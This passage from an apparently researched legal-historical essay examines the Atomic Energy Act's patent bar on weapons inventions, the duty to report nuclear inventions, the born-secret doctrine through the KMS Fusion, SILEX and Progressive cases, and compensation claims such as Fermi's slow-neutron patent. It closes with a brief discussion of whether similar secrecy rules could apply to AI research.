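The bar can also apply to an invention that is new only because it is used in a weapon. A patent must claim something new, so if engineers already knew how to make a certain kind of switch, an inventor could not patent the switch in general. A claim limited to its use in an atomic bomb might be new, but section 151(a) would bar it. General wording therefore avoids the bar only when the general version of the invention is also new.

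Section 151(a) makes no exception for inventions that make weapons safer. Read literally, it bars a patent on a lock that prevents the unauthorised firing of a warhead, if the lock has no other use. In practice, the inventor could probably describe it as a lock for any dangerous machine.

The bar applies to the government too, so after 1946 the USPTO could not grant the wartime patent applications for the bomb itself. The government could patent bomb parts only if they had some other use.

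Nobody seems to have published a count of rejections under section 151(a). BlueIron IP's *§2104.01 Barred by Atomic Energy Act*, a private firm's copy of a section of the USPTO's examiner manual, describes the procedure but gives no numbers. Licensing and Review staff screen every application for atomic subject matter, and only they may reject one under section 151(a). An ordinary examiner who thinks a claim covers an atomic weapon must refer the application to them.

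Court records suggest that disputes over the bar are rare. OpenJurist, a legal database, lists *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, a case about bacteria, as the leading decision that cites the section. The scarcity of disputes is weak evidence about the number of rejections, however, because applicants might give up without appealing or reword their claims after a first rejection. In addition, the people most likely to invent a warhead part work for the government or its contractors and have little reason to fight for a patent of their own.

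Such a count also should not include every failed application on an atomic subject. In *Fletcher v. Watson*, the applicants had already sought compensation from the Atomic Energy Commission, which found that their alleged inventions were not useful for producing fissionable material or for using it in a weapon. They then failed under ordinary patent law, because the Patent Office and a federal trial court found their descriptions too vague.

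### A flaw or the intended design

Critics of the narrow test can point out that its result depends heavily on how the patent is worded. Hornig's switch did the same thing in the bomb whether its patent mentioned bombs or electrical circuits. A small or distant civilian use also exempts an invention from the bar even if its main use is in weapons, as Brueckner's pellet shows. And subsection (b) makes the weapons use cheaper rather than discouraging it, because the patent owner can neither prevent that use nor charge for it.

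There is good evidence that Congress still wanted a narrow bar. President Eisenhower's request for a new Act included making private patents available in a wider area. Congress kept "solely" in subsection (a) and wrote subsection (b) for inventions with other uses. It would not have needed two subsections if it had wanted to deny patents to everything of military value. The Department of Energy, which had more reason than the USPTO to worry about weapons, read the history the same way.

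Congress may also have wanted to keep private owners from delaying the government's weapons program or charging for the use of their inventions in it. The test in subsection (a) doesn't need to be broad for that purpose, because subsection (b) removes patent rights over weapons uses even if an inventor gets around (a) with a clever description. The inventor still gets a patent on the civilian uses, which Congress was willing to allow.

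The narrow test allows patents that reveal weapons information, but this is not a serious flaw, because the bar's main purpose is not to keep such information out of print. Anyone can look up Ayers's patent and see part of an atomic bomb in the drawings. The government kept the application secret for years, however, and the patent issued only after officials declassified it. A broader section 151(a) would have denied the government its patent on the switch, though officials could still have published the same drawings in another form.

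## The duty to report nuclear inventions

Section 151(c) of the Atomic Energy Act requires people who make nuclear inventions to report them to the Atomic Energy Commission (now the Department of Energy). This duty covers far more inventions than the bar on weapons patents does, and it applies whether or not the inventor wants a patent. The bar gives the government no information about the inventions it excludes and, if anything, gives their inventors a reason to avoid the USPTO.

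### Who must report, and what

In the U.S. Code, the duty falls on "any person who has made or hereafter makes" a nuclear invention, whether a hobbyist, a government contractor or a reactor operator. The duty covers only the inventor, so an investor or colleague who hears about the invention does not have to report it.

The invention must be "useful in the production or utilization of special nuclear material or atomic energy". The Atomic Energy Act's definitions, reprinted in *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991), make this category very broad. Producing special nuclear material includes refining it, separating it from other substances and making more of it, so a uranium centrifuge counts, as does a chemical process for recovering plutonium from used reactor fuel. Reactor controls count because they help to use atomic energy. Read literally,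 the definitions also cover a household smoke detector containing a speck of radioactive americium, because atomic energy includes the energy from any nuclear transformation, and radioactive decay is one.

The duty to report is broader than the bar in section 151(a) because it lacks the limiting words "solely" and "in an atomic weapon". An invention with any nuclear use, military or civilian, must be reported, even if a single use outside weapons exempts it from the bar. Keith Brueckner's fusion pellet, for example, was not barred but was still the kind of invention that people must report. The duty also covers any useful "discovery", whether or not a patent could protect it.

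Read literally, the duty to report would require makers of ordinary pumps and valves to write to the Department of Energy, since reactors need both. The way the deadline works makes most of these reports unnecessary.

### When the 180 days begin

An inventor must report an invention within 180 days of first discovering, or first having "reason to believe", that it has a nuclear use. A valve maker who has never thought about reactors, and has had no reason to, has no duty to report. But inventors cannot put off the deadline by ignoring the obvious, because having "reason to believe" is enough to start the 180 days. A detailed enquiry from a reactor operator would probably start them even if the inventor never answered it.

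Since 1946, Congress has tripled the time limit for reporting and changed when it starts and which inventions must be reported. The table draws on a copy of the 1946 Act published by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and on the Atomic Energy Commission's explanation of the later changes in *AEC Omnibus Bills, 1961, and Amendment to Section 170* (1961), the record of a hearing by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

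| Year | Time limit | Starting point | Inventions useful in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 60 days | The latest of three dates: when the Act became law, when the inventor completed the invention, and when the inventor had reason to believe it had such a use | Producing fissionable material, or using it or atomic energy for a military weapon |
| 1954 | 90 days | The later of completion and reason to believe | Producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy |
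| 1961 | 180 days | Reason to believe | The same as in 1954 |

In 1946 the duty to report had the same scope as the bar on patents, except that only the bar included the word "solely". In 1954 Congress narrowed the bar to weapons but extended the duty to civilian uses of atomic energy, which it was opening to private companies at the same time.

The Commission proposed the 1961 changes after a similar bill had run out of time the year before. It justified the longer deadline only by calling 180 days "a more reasonable period". It called the reference to completion superfluous because it thought the other starting point covered every case. That is right if an invention does not exist until the inventor has completed it, because nobody can have reason to believe that a nonexistent invention is useful. But an engineer may work out a new reactor control on paper two years before building it.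 Under the 1954 wording, the engineer could safely wait to report the control until 90 days after completing it. Since 1961, the government has been able to argue that the reporting period began when the engineer made the drawings.

*Public Law 87-206* made these changes in September 1961 and also replaced section 151's heading, "Military utilization". The Commission considered that heading inadequate because the section also covered reports on civilian inventions.

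### Why a patent application is enough

Inventors do not have to send a report if they file a US patent application describing the invention within the same 180 days. The government gets much the same information either way. A report must contain a "complete description" of the invention, much as a patent application must. Under subsection (d), the USPTO must notify the Commission of every application that, in the USPTO director's opinion, discloses an invention of the kind covered by subsection (c), and must give the Commission access to it.

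The application must describe the invention but need not result in a patent. An inventor could satisfy subsection (c) by applying for a patent on a warhead part, even though subsection (a) bars the patent. An application filed on day 200 is too late. One filed only in France does not count, presumably because the French patent office has no duty to tell the Department of Energy about it.

Reports are riskier for inventors who rely on trade secrets, since a leak could destroy the secret. Subsection (e), which Congress added in 1961, requires the Commission to keep reports and applications confidential and bars it from releasing information about them without the permission of the inventor or owner. The Commission told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the subsection only wrote existing practice into law, and that its wording closely followed the confidentiality rule for patent applications.

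There are two broad exceptions. The Commission may disclose information as needed to carry out any Act of Congress, or in "special circumstances" that it determines itself. Subsection (e) also restricts only what the Commission discloses to others. It does not stop the government from using an unpatented invention, and an inventor without a patent could not sue for infringement.

### How the Patent Office finds nuclear applications

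According to BlueIron IP's copy of the examiner manual, the Licensing and Review staff who screen incoming applications must refer to the Department of Energy any application that discloses, appears to disclose or purports to disclose an atomic invention. A referral is not a finding that the invention is useful or that it falls within the Act, so even an unworkable design for a fusion machine is referred. Examiners must also check papers that applicants add later, in case an amendment introduces nuclear subject matter.

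In 1991, according to *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office*, the group that did this work had about 60 professional staff, including some 50 examiners with clearance for national security and atomic information. The examiners also looked for other military technology, using a confidential list of 21 technology groups, and referred an application to the defence agencies if publishing it might harm national security. They sent atomic applications to the Department of Energy because of their subject alone, without having to predict any harm. The office usually did not refer inventions to the defence agencies if all the inventors were foreign, but it still sent atomic ones to the Department of Energy.

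The Department of Energy can also use these applications to recommend a secrecy order and to check whether the government owns the invention. For the ownership check, applicants must supply a sworn statement about how they made the invention.

### A detector with a late nuclear use

Suppose an independent engineer finishes a sensor for very faint light on 1 March 2025 and starts selling it to astronomers. The engineer has no connection with the nuclear industry and no reason to report anything. On 10 January 2026, a power company writes that the sensor, attached to a crystal that glows when radiation hits it, could monitor the power of its reactor. The engineer puts the letter aside, then tests the idea on 20 March 2026 and finds that the company was right.

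The safe deadline for the engineer's report is 9 July 2026, counted from the letter. The letter was specific and came from people who run a reactor, so it probably gave the engineer immediate reason to believe the invention had a nuclear use. Counting from the test would move the deadline to 16 September. Counted from the letter, the 60 days of the 1946 Act would have run out on 11 March, and the 90 days of the 1954 Act on 10 April.

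The engineer can meet the deadline with either a report or a patent application, but the application may no longer be worth much. US patent law gives inventors one year to apply after they first sell an invention, and for the sensor that year ended in early March. The engineer might still get a patent on the combination of sensor and crystal, if it is new and not obvious. Without that prospect, the engineer's only reason to tell the government is the legal duty to do so.

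Now suppose the engineer had applied for a patent in April 2025, when the sensor was only for telescopes. The wording leaves unclear whether the engineer would still have to report the nuclear use. Read literally, it requires no further report, because the application describes the sensor and the engineer filed it before the deadline. But the Department of Energy could argue that the nuclear use is a separate "discovery", which the application does not describe. The USPTO would have had no reason to send the department an application about telescopes, so the department might never hear of the nuclear use. A cautious engineer would therefore send a short report.

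### Penalties and compliance

Section 151 sets no penalty for failing to report, but the Act has a general one. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who wilfully violates a provision that has no penalty of its own faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. If the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, the maximum rises to $20,000 and twenty years. *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* places the penalties for not reporting in a later group of sections. That looks like a mistake, because the group begins with the crimes of disclosing, acquiring and tampering with Restricted Data, and an inventor who only fails to report an invention has committed none of them.

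An inventor can miss the deadline without committing a crime. The engineer's 180 days might run out because of a letter the engineer never took seriously. To show that the failure was wilful, a prosecutor would normally have to prove that the engineer knew staying silent was unlawful, and few inventors outside the nuclear industry are likely to have heard of section 151(c).

It is unclear whether the government has ever prosecuted anyone for failing to report. A count of the reports is also hard to find. When the Commission explained its 1961 request for the longer deadline, it did not say how many reports it received or how many came late. The Department of Energy's single new secrecy order in fiscal year 2024 suggests that screening now finds few nuclear secrets in patent applications, but it does not show how many inventors fail to report.

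### Reporting without the prospect of a patent

Many nuclear inventors probably comply without thinking about the duty. They apply for a patent because they want exclusive rights, and the USPTO informs the Department of Energy. Brueckner, for example, applied to protect his own position. Applications like his are not evidence that the duty works, because the inventors would have filed them anyway.

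The duty matters only for inventors who prefer a trade secret or cannot get a patent, and it offers them little. They must give the government a full description, get no exclusive rights in return and must trust officials to keep it confidential. The Act does allow for awards, but according to *Incentives & Awards*, the Patent Compensation Board acted more as a substitute for a court than as a source of incentives. Staying silent carries no penalty unless the government finds out and can prove wilfulness.

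The Manhattan Project's patent lawyers had much more leverage than the government has under Section 151(c), because they could withhold a contractor's final payment and knew whose notebooks to ask about. Section 151(c) applies to people the government does not pay and may never have heard of.

The duty does little to keep secrets either. Section 151 gives inventors almost six months to report and does not forbid them to publish before then, although the Act's separate secrecy rules may. If the Commission had relied on the reports for early warning of dangerous inventions, it probably would not have asked Congress to extend the deadline by three months. By 1961 it also had less to protect. It told Congress that it had declassified, or could declassify, most technical data outside weapons technology.

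Subsection (c) would still have some effect if nobody ever sent in a report, because subsection (d) uses it to define which applications the USPTO must forward. But inventors apply only if they want patents, and a broader bar would leave fewer of them with a reason to apply. The loss of information was small for atomic weapons, because the people who may lawfully work on them do so under the government's own program, and the government can learn of their inventions in other ways. Private companies do much of the work in AI, and barring patents on hazardous AI techniques would remove one of their reasons to describe those techniques to the government. A duty to report could make up for that only if the government could check on the companies or gave them something in return.

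## Nuclear information that is secret from the moment it exists

Nuclear inventors have 180 days to meet the duty to report, but the Atomic Energy Act makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. This rule, known as the born-secret doctrine, applies to private citizens as well as government scientists, and to information the government has never seen.

### How the definition works

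The Act calls this information Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's rules repeat the definition in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (eCFR, 2018). It covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified or removed from the category.

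The "born secret" doctrine follows from this definition, although the phrase does not appear in it. The words "all data" include anyone's data, and the exception requires an official decision to declassify. An idea that an engineer had this morning is therefore already Restricted Data if it concerns one of the three subjects, because no official can have declassified it yet.

The engineer has not committed a crime by having the idea. The U.S. Code makes it a crime to pass the idea on with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do either. The government can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break this law.

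The department's rules keep less information secret than the definition alone would. New information that fits the definition counts as secret until the department's director of classification reviews it. The director may then classify it only if its release is likely to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security", and may not do so if there is significant doubt about the need. The rules presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are secret. They presume that basic science, including mathematics, and most information about civilian power reactors are not secret, but this presumption does not cover uranium enrichment.

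If a private person produced the information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify it, in writing, and the department must publish a notice. The department adopted these safeguards in 1998 after public interest groups criticised the idea of private Restricted Data, according to *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) in Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Act makes a private idea secret at once, but the rules treat the Secretary's decision as what classifies it. The idea's status is therefore unclear until the Secretary decides, and a cautious inventor would keep quiet in the meantime.

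### Ordinary secrets and unpatentable inventions

Ordinary information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. Under the executive order on classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Secrecy News uses the example of a private citizen who sketches a nuclear weapon on a napkin. The government could in theory claim the napkin, but if the sketch were of a new spy plane, the classification rules would not apply.

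The patent bar does not restrict what inventors may say about their inventions. The rule on Restricted Data does, but it does not affect who may own a patent. The two rules also cover different things. An inventor can seek a patent on a method of enriching uranium, though its important details are probably Restricted Data. A part from an old, declassified warhead may be unpatentable even though anyone may discuss it.

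Inventors can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent, but they cannot avoid the rule on Restricted Data that way.

### KMS Fusion and the Atomic Energy Commission

Keith Brueckner, whose fuel pellet later became the test case for the patent bar, ran into the secrecy rule in 1969. He told Wellerstein that the Atomic Energy Commission said his laser-fusion work was classified and had to stop. Brueckner and Keeve Siegel, the head of KMS Industries, appealed to the Commission's governing board, which let the work continue as a classified project. Brueckner recalled a delay of only a few months and thought the officials had been strict but fair. Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a less friendly impression.

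The research went ahead despite the restriction. According to GAO, the congressional audit agency, KMS Fusion was formed in 1971, demonstrated compression of its fuel targets in July 1973, and produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States on 1 May 1974.

Secrecy did put the company at a disadvantage in publishing. In 1972 John Nuckolls and colleagues at the government's Livermore weapons laboratory published a paper on compressing fuel with lasers. Brueckner was upset because it contained points he had not been allowed to make. He accepted that the laboratory could more easily get its results declassified, but his company needed permission to publish from an agency whose own laboratories were competing with it. Other parts of the field stayed secret much longer. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) dates the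 decision to declassify some of them to December 1993.

KMS is an imperfect example of private information. As a government consultant, Brueckner had learned how a hydrogen bomb works, and Scienceline reports that he sought Department of Defense money for his early theoretical studies. The government might therefore have been able to classify some of the work under its ordinary rules.

Lasers have many uses. Under the AEC's *Classification Bulletin WNP-28* (1969), classified information about most lasers counted as Restricted Data only insofar as it revealed a use in atomic weapons, in producing special nuclear material or in getting energy from that material. Section 151(b) takes a similar approach to patents.

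### How secret knowledge can defeat a patent

James Tuck, a physicist at Los Alamos, accused Brueckner of stealing the idea of laser fusion from the weapons laboratories. Ray Kidder of Livermore maintained that his laboratory had studied it since about 1960. Such a history can prevent an outsider from getting a patent. Under section 155 of the Act, as published on govinfo, earlier knowledge or use of a nuclear invention bars a patent "even though such prior knowledge or use was under secrecy" within the atomic energy program.

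In most fields, an invention that someone else kept secret does not stop a later inventor from getting a patent. Suppose an engineer at a private company applies in 2026 to patent a new reactor control rod, and a classified 1985 report in a government laboratory describes the same rod. Section 155 bars the patent, even though the engineer could not have found the report and may still not be allowed to read it.

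Section 155 prevents outsiders from gaining exclusive rights over something the program already had, and spares the government from compensating them for using it. It does little for secrecy, and refusing a patent on this ground might even reveal to the applicant that the program had worked on the same thing.

Brueckner got his patent, so the laboratories' earlier work evidently did not defeat it. To do so, that work would have had to include the particular pellet he claimed, not just general knowledge of how to compress fuel with a laser.

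### SILEX

In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified parts of SILEX, a privately developed process for enriching uranium with lasers. According to the department's notice in the Federal Register (2001), the Australian company Silex Systems had been developing the process since 1992, and the American company USEC had bought rights to it in 1996. The notice was a few sentences long and gave no technical reasons.

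The owners did not contest the decision. They wanted to use the process commercially in the United States, and Silex Systems' *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology* explains that the two governments had signed an agreement in May 2000 to make this possible. Secrecy also kept the details from competitors. The department's rules forbid officials to classify information to restrain competition, but classification can have that effect unintentionally.

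FAS at first described SILEX as the only case of its kind, but withdrew this after hearing from two former heads of the department's classification office. According to FAS's correction, one recalled that some of KMS Fusion's technology had been classified, and the other remembered a different laser enrichment process. The second also cited a 1972 public notice in which the Commission told anyone working on isotope separation to contact it once they had shown that a process worked, so that it could tell them what they had to keep secret. Although such information is secret from the moment it exists, officials still have to find out who has it.

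Work on SILEX has continued despite its classification. FAS reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a plant in North Carolina to use the process. According to CSIS's *SILEX*, the developer, Global Laser Enrichment, announced a successful large-scale demonstration in September 2025.

Secrecy has made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the SILEX process could help nuclear weapons spread. Arms control groups argued that it could. CounterPunch's *Secrets and Shortcuts* (2026), an opinion piece by an activist and physicist, cites research suggesting that the process cannot efficiently make weapons-grade uranium. It also criticizes the blacking out of 274 pages in the company's application for a plant in Kentucky.

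### The magazine that refused

KMS and Silex cooperated with the government, but *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, did not. In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for the magazine about how a hydrogen bomb works. The managing editor sent the Department of Energy a copy and asked it to check the technical details, according to *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979). Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued.

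The magazine argued that Morland had used only information that anyone could find. The government said that much of it had never been published, and that public information could become secret again if a writer combined it and the result threatened immediate and irreparable harm. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, stated under oath that the design in the article was not in the public literature. But an affidavit in Opinion Archives' *The United States vs. The Progressive* said that the basic secret took up only eleven lines of the manuscript, and that independent experts might well find that many competent scientists could work it out from public sources.

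Judge Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, since that would take a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought it could keep a medium-sized country from pursuing the wrong ideas. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked a feature of the chain reaction that now seems elementary. Nobody noticed the mistake for about a year.

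In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already out. Two classified weapons reports had mistakenly been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years, and the government agreed that one of them revealed all three of the bomb's key concepts. Newspapers and magazines had also begun to print guesses. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused. Warren held that an official error did not put the reports in the public domain, and he found the press articles too vague and speculative to count. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read the reports.

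Other newspapers then published the information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court ruled on the injunction. Warren had decided only that the government was likely to win, so the trial court never reached a final judgment on the doctrine.

### The free-speech objection

American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance, is unconstitutional. The born-secret doctrine is especially open to this objection because it covers what private people work out for themselves. FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* calls its use on private research "constitutionally questionable". Enforcing the rule can also restrict debate about it. *The Progressive*'s editor, Erwin Knoll, told MPR (1979) that under the injunction he could neither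 discuss the article's contents nor confirm or deny what others had published, which made it hard to explain the case to the public.

The government replied that free speech has always had narrow exceptions for national security. In 1931 the Supreme Court had said that a government could stop the publication of troop movements in wartime, and Warren thought the design of a hydrogen bomb was comparable. The government wanted to remove only certain technical passages, and Warren saw no reason why the public needed them to debate nuclear policy.

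That last point is weaker than it looks, because Knoll wanted to show that official secrecy did not work, and the technical passages were his evidence. Without them, readers would have had to take his word that a reporter could find out how the bomb worked.

Warren also relied on what he called the "disparity of risk". The country could later repair the damage to press freedom if he wrongly stopped the article, but wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear annihilation. This compares how bad the two mistakes would be but not how likely they are, so it could justify suppressing almost anything with a remote connection to nuclear war. In his findings of fact, Warren described the harm with varying certainty, writing in one that publication "could materially reduce" the time some countries needed to build a bomb and in another that it "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage".

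The injunction is easier to defend than the doctrine. Warren ruled on one article about the most destructive weapon in existence, and said he would have stopped its publication even without the Atomic Energy Act. He did not decide that the government may suppress everything defined as Restricted Data, most of which is much less dangerous.

### Born-secret rules and AI

In the *Progressive* case, FAS warned Warren that other technologies might raise the same problem. It said that genetic engineering, for example, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish, while also raising policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

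In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher, of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call the Atomic Energy Act a "ready precedent" for classifying dangerous AI research, including research outside government. The aim would be to keep dangerous methods from malicious groups and rival countries. They consider this sound policy but do not say it should be a priority, and they think Congress would have to pass a new law.

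Mark and Scher also expect a born-secret rule for AI to have trouble in court. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, which people write, read and discuss, but not the model's weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training, because those are instructions to a machine. A hazardous AI technique is more likely to be an algorithm than a set of weights, so the rule would apply where the constitutional protection is strongest. To stop a researcher from publishing, the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm. For nuclear weapons it could cite the bomb's known effects, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

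Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson warn in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the existing nuclear rule may already apply to some AI models. If a chatbot explains how to build a nuclear bomb, the answer may be Restricted Data even if the model pieced it together from public sources. A company may be able to filter out such answers while the model stays on its servers. If it releases the weights, filtering becomes very difficult, and the weights themselves may be born secret. Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers how to test for this. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that it might be better for governments to act at a later stage. Their warning concerns nuclear information inside AI models, whereas Mark and Scher's proposal would make AI research itself secret.

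### Knowledge that is already public

The Department of Energy's rules would leave much of AI research unclassified if officials applied them to it. Before classifying new information, the director must consider whether it is so widely known, or so obvious to experts, that keeping it secret would damage the credibility of the classification system. New information in a field that officials have already declassified is exempt if it has spread widely in the open literature. The rules also presume that basic mathematics, which makes up a good part of many AI techniques, is not secret. A training method that engineers around the world already use would not qualify for classification under these rules.

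Declaring a published method secret could also be counterproductive. People with access to Restricted Data are not allowed to comment on nuclear secrets that appear in the press, because a comment could confirm that the information is accurate. A public list of forbidden AI techniques would similarly show readers which published ideas the government considers most dangerous. A secret list would avoid this, but researchers would not know what they were forbidden to discuss.

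A new combination of published ideas is a harder case. The government's argument in *Progressive* would cover it, and Warren accepted that a skilled writer can make something new and dangerous from scattered facts. But his injunction failed within months because other people could do the same. Secrecy about bombs can still work after some failures of this kind, because a country that learns the design still needs nuclear material and a large industry. Mark and Scher point out that the barriers to developing AI are much lower, and that a person can share AI research and even begin developing AI on a personal computer.

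The doctrine would work best for a new method that only a few people at one company know. SILEX was in roughly this position, and its owners had their own reasons to keep it secret. AI companies already keep some methods secret, so a born-secret rule would mainly add criminal penalties and let officials control whom the company could tell. The rule would not, by itself, stop the company from using the method.

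## Compensation for barred and taken inventions

When Congress revoked atomic patents in 1946, it promised to pay the owners. The Patent Compensation Board, a tribunal inside the Atomic Energy Commission, considered their claims. The Act listed factors for the Board to weigh but gave no formula for calculating an amount. For many of these inventions, the government was the only lawful buyer.

### Three kinds of payment

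Section 157 of the Act provides for three payments: just compensation for owners whose existing patent rights the Act revoked, a reasonable royalty for owners who still have their patents but must let others use them under a compulsory licence, and an award for inventors entitled to neither.

Someone who held a patent on a bomb part in 1946 was therefore owed just compensation, while an inventor of a bomb part today can't patent it and can only ask for an award. The Commission (now the Department of Energy) "may grant" one but doesn't have to, and the inventor must first have reported the invention as required.

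The same section allows awards for especially meritorious work on atomic energy, whether or not the person invented anything. The Commission used it to create the Enrico Fermi Award in 1954 and the Ernest O. Lawrence Award in 1959. According to *Incentives & Awards*, these prizes were the Commission's main effort to reward people, and they had nothing to do with the Board.

In setting a royalty, the Commission must consider:

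- the Board's advice
- any defence that a person sued for infringing the patent could raise
- how far federally financed research contributed to the invention
- how useful, new and important the invention is

The Commission may also consider what the owner spent on developing the invention or buying the patent. When it determines just compensation or an award, it must also consider the actual use of the invention. The Act does not say how much weight each factor should get. Applicants must file within six years after their right to payment arises, a limit Congress added in 1961.

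### The Fletchers ask for all three

In September 1948 William and Nellie Fletcher applied simultaneously for a royalty, just compensation and an award. Between them they owned a 1929 patent on communication circuits, a 1936 patent on decorative lighting effects and a pending application on "electrical methods and apparatus". They alleged that the government was using their inventions in its laboratories and in about 136 institutions.

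The Commission refused, and the Fletchers, representing themselves, appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. *Fletcher v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1951) is useful mainly because the judges had to separate the three payments. The Fletchers could not receive a royalty because the Commission had never opened their patents to compulsory licensing. The 1946 Act sent disputes over just compensation to other courts, and the judges added that this claim would have failed anyway because there was good evidence that neither patent was useful for making fissionable material or weapons. One of the patents had also expired before the Act took effect.

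The court set four conditions for an award. The inventor must have made an invention useful for fissionable material or atomic weapons, must have no patent that would support a claim for just compensation, and must have fully disclosed the invention. The Commission must also have used it. The statute contained only the first three conditions, and the judges inferred the fourth. That condition makes an award a poor incentive to report dangerous inventions, because an inventor who discloses a workable weapon that the government decides not to build gets nothing. The 1954 Act requires the Commission to consider actual use but does not expressly make it a condition.

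The Fletchers' application would probably have failed under any test. One passage described releasing atomic energy by "super-discharging". In an opinion quoted in *Fletcher v. Watson*, the Board found "no comprehensible teaching" in the application, and the Fletchers added little at the hearings, where they had a full opportunity to explain it. The case is therefore poor evidence of how the Board treated serious inventors.

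### The Board's record

The Board resembled a court, but the Commission appointed its members and would have to pay any compensation. Under the Atomic Energy Commission's *Procedure on Applications for Determination of Reasonable Royalty Fee or Other Compensation* (1948), the Commission's staff first examined a claim and could offer to buy the invention. The Commission's lawyers had four months to file a response, not counting time the two sides spent negotiating. The Board then heard witnesses, allowed cross-examination and issued written findings.

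According to *Incentives & Awards*, the Board had docketed 38 cases and decided 29 by about 1976. Claimants appealed seven decisions to the courts, which upheld the Board in four. Half the cases took more than three years and four months. Six were pending for more than five years, one of them for 18. The study attributes the long delays to appeals, drawn-out settlement talks, and the illness or death of Board members.

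According to the study, this record was good compared with how federal courts handled patent cases. But the Board's figures start from the date it docketed a claim, and some inventors had already been asking for money for years by then.

Four major claims, which concerned reactors and enriched uranium worth billions of dollars, settled for less than $1 million in total. The study, which gives the view of the side that paid, describes these settlements as amicable and credits the Board's thorough procedure. Turchetti, who used the private letters of Fermi's group, describes one settlement very differently.

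### Nine years for the slow-neutron patent

In Rome in 1934, Fermi and his colleagues discovered that neutrons slow down when they pass through paraffin and other hydrogen-rich substances, and that slow neutrons react much more readily with atomic nuclei. They received a US patent on the process in July 1940. The reactors that made plutonium for the first bombs relied on slowing neutrons. Gabriello Giannini, a former student of Fermi's, handled the patent through his company, which was to receive an eighth of any payment.

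In early 1944, Fermi and Emilio Segrè began seeking an offer from Captain Lavender, the head of the wartime patent program. Fermi would have accepted about $450,000. They met Lavender at Los Alamos in July but reached no agreement. They could not tell Giannini why the patent had suddenly become valuable, because that would have revealed the bomb project.

After Hiroshima, in October 1945, Giannini wrote to Vannevar Bush. According to Turchetti, Bush promised compensation and agreed on about $900,000. No payment followed. In June 1946 the group's lawyer, Lawrence Bernard, offered to sell the patent for at least $450,000. Within two months, Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act, and the new Atomic Energy Commission became responsible for the claim.

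The Commission took until June 1948 to issue rules for such claims. That October, Bernard applied for $1 million plus $100,000 a year until the patent expired in 1957, or $1.9 million in all. He indicated unofficially that the group would still accept $900,000.

In June 1949 Bennett Boskey, a lawyer for the Commission, replied with a long list of objections. He denied that the patented process was essential for making fissionable material or had been the basis for developing the bomb. He pointed out that some of the claimants were still Italian citizens, whose rights were limited by the 1947 peace treaty. He argued that Fermi could not claim money from the Commission while serving on its General Advisory Committee. The Department of Justice decided that Fermi had committed no crime but had a conflict of interest, which also invalidated his colleagues' claims. Congress soon changed the law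 so that committee members could bring patent claims.

In August 1950 Giannini and Bernard tried to pressure the Commission by suing for $10 million in the Court of Claims. Fermi warned that such a high figure would turn the public against them. Less than a month later, one of the inventors, Bruno Pontecorvo, who worked at a British nuclear laboratory, fled to the Soviet Union. Giannini dropped the lawsuit and for a time wanted nothing more to do with the claim. Commission officials advised Segrè to settle for much less than the group had asked for.

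In 1951 the group lowered its request to about a third of the 1945 figure. That December Franco Rasetti, another of the inventors, complained to Segrè that the Commission had gone silent again and could do whatever it wanted. The Commission agreed to $300,000 in November 1952 and announced the payment on 31 July 1953. According to Physics Today's *Patent Claim Settled* (1953), the money covered the partial revocation of the patent and its infringement by the Manhattan Project and the Commission. Each inventor received about $28,000 after tax, except Pontecorvo, whose share went back to the Commission.

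The price fell by two-thirds between 1945 and 1953, although no one had found that slow neutrons were less important to reactors. Boskey's objections may have justified some of the reduction, since a patent on one way of slowing neutrons need not cover every reactor. The settlement did not resolve that question. But the claimants' citizenship, Fermi's committee seat and Pontecorvo's defection also weakened the group's position, though none of them affected the invention's value.

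### Plutonium and gaseous diffusion

The plutonium claim began with a dispute over who owned the work that Glenn Seaborg, Joseph Kennedy, Arthur Wahl and Segrè did at Berkeley before they had a government contract. The inventors wanted the rights for themselves, Bush wanted them for the government, and the University of California's governing board, the Regents, wanted them for the university. According to Wellerstein, only a couple of the Regents knew what the patents were about.

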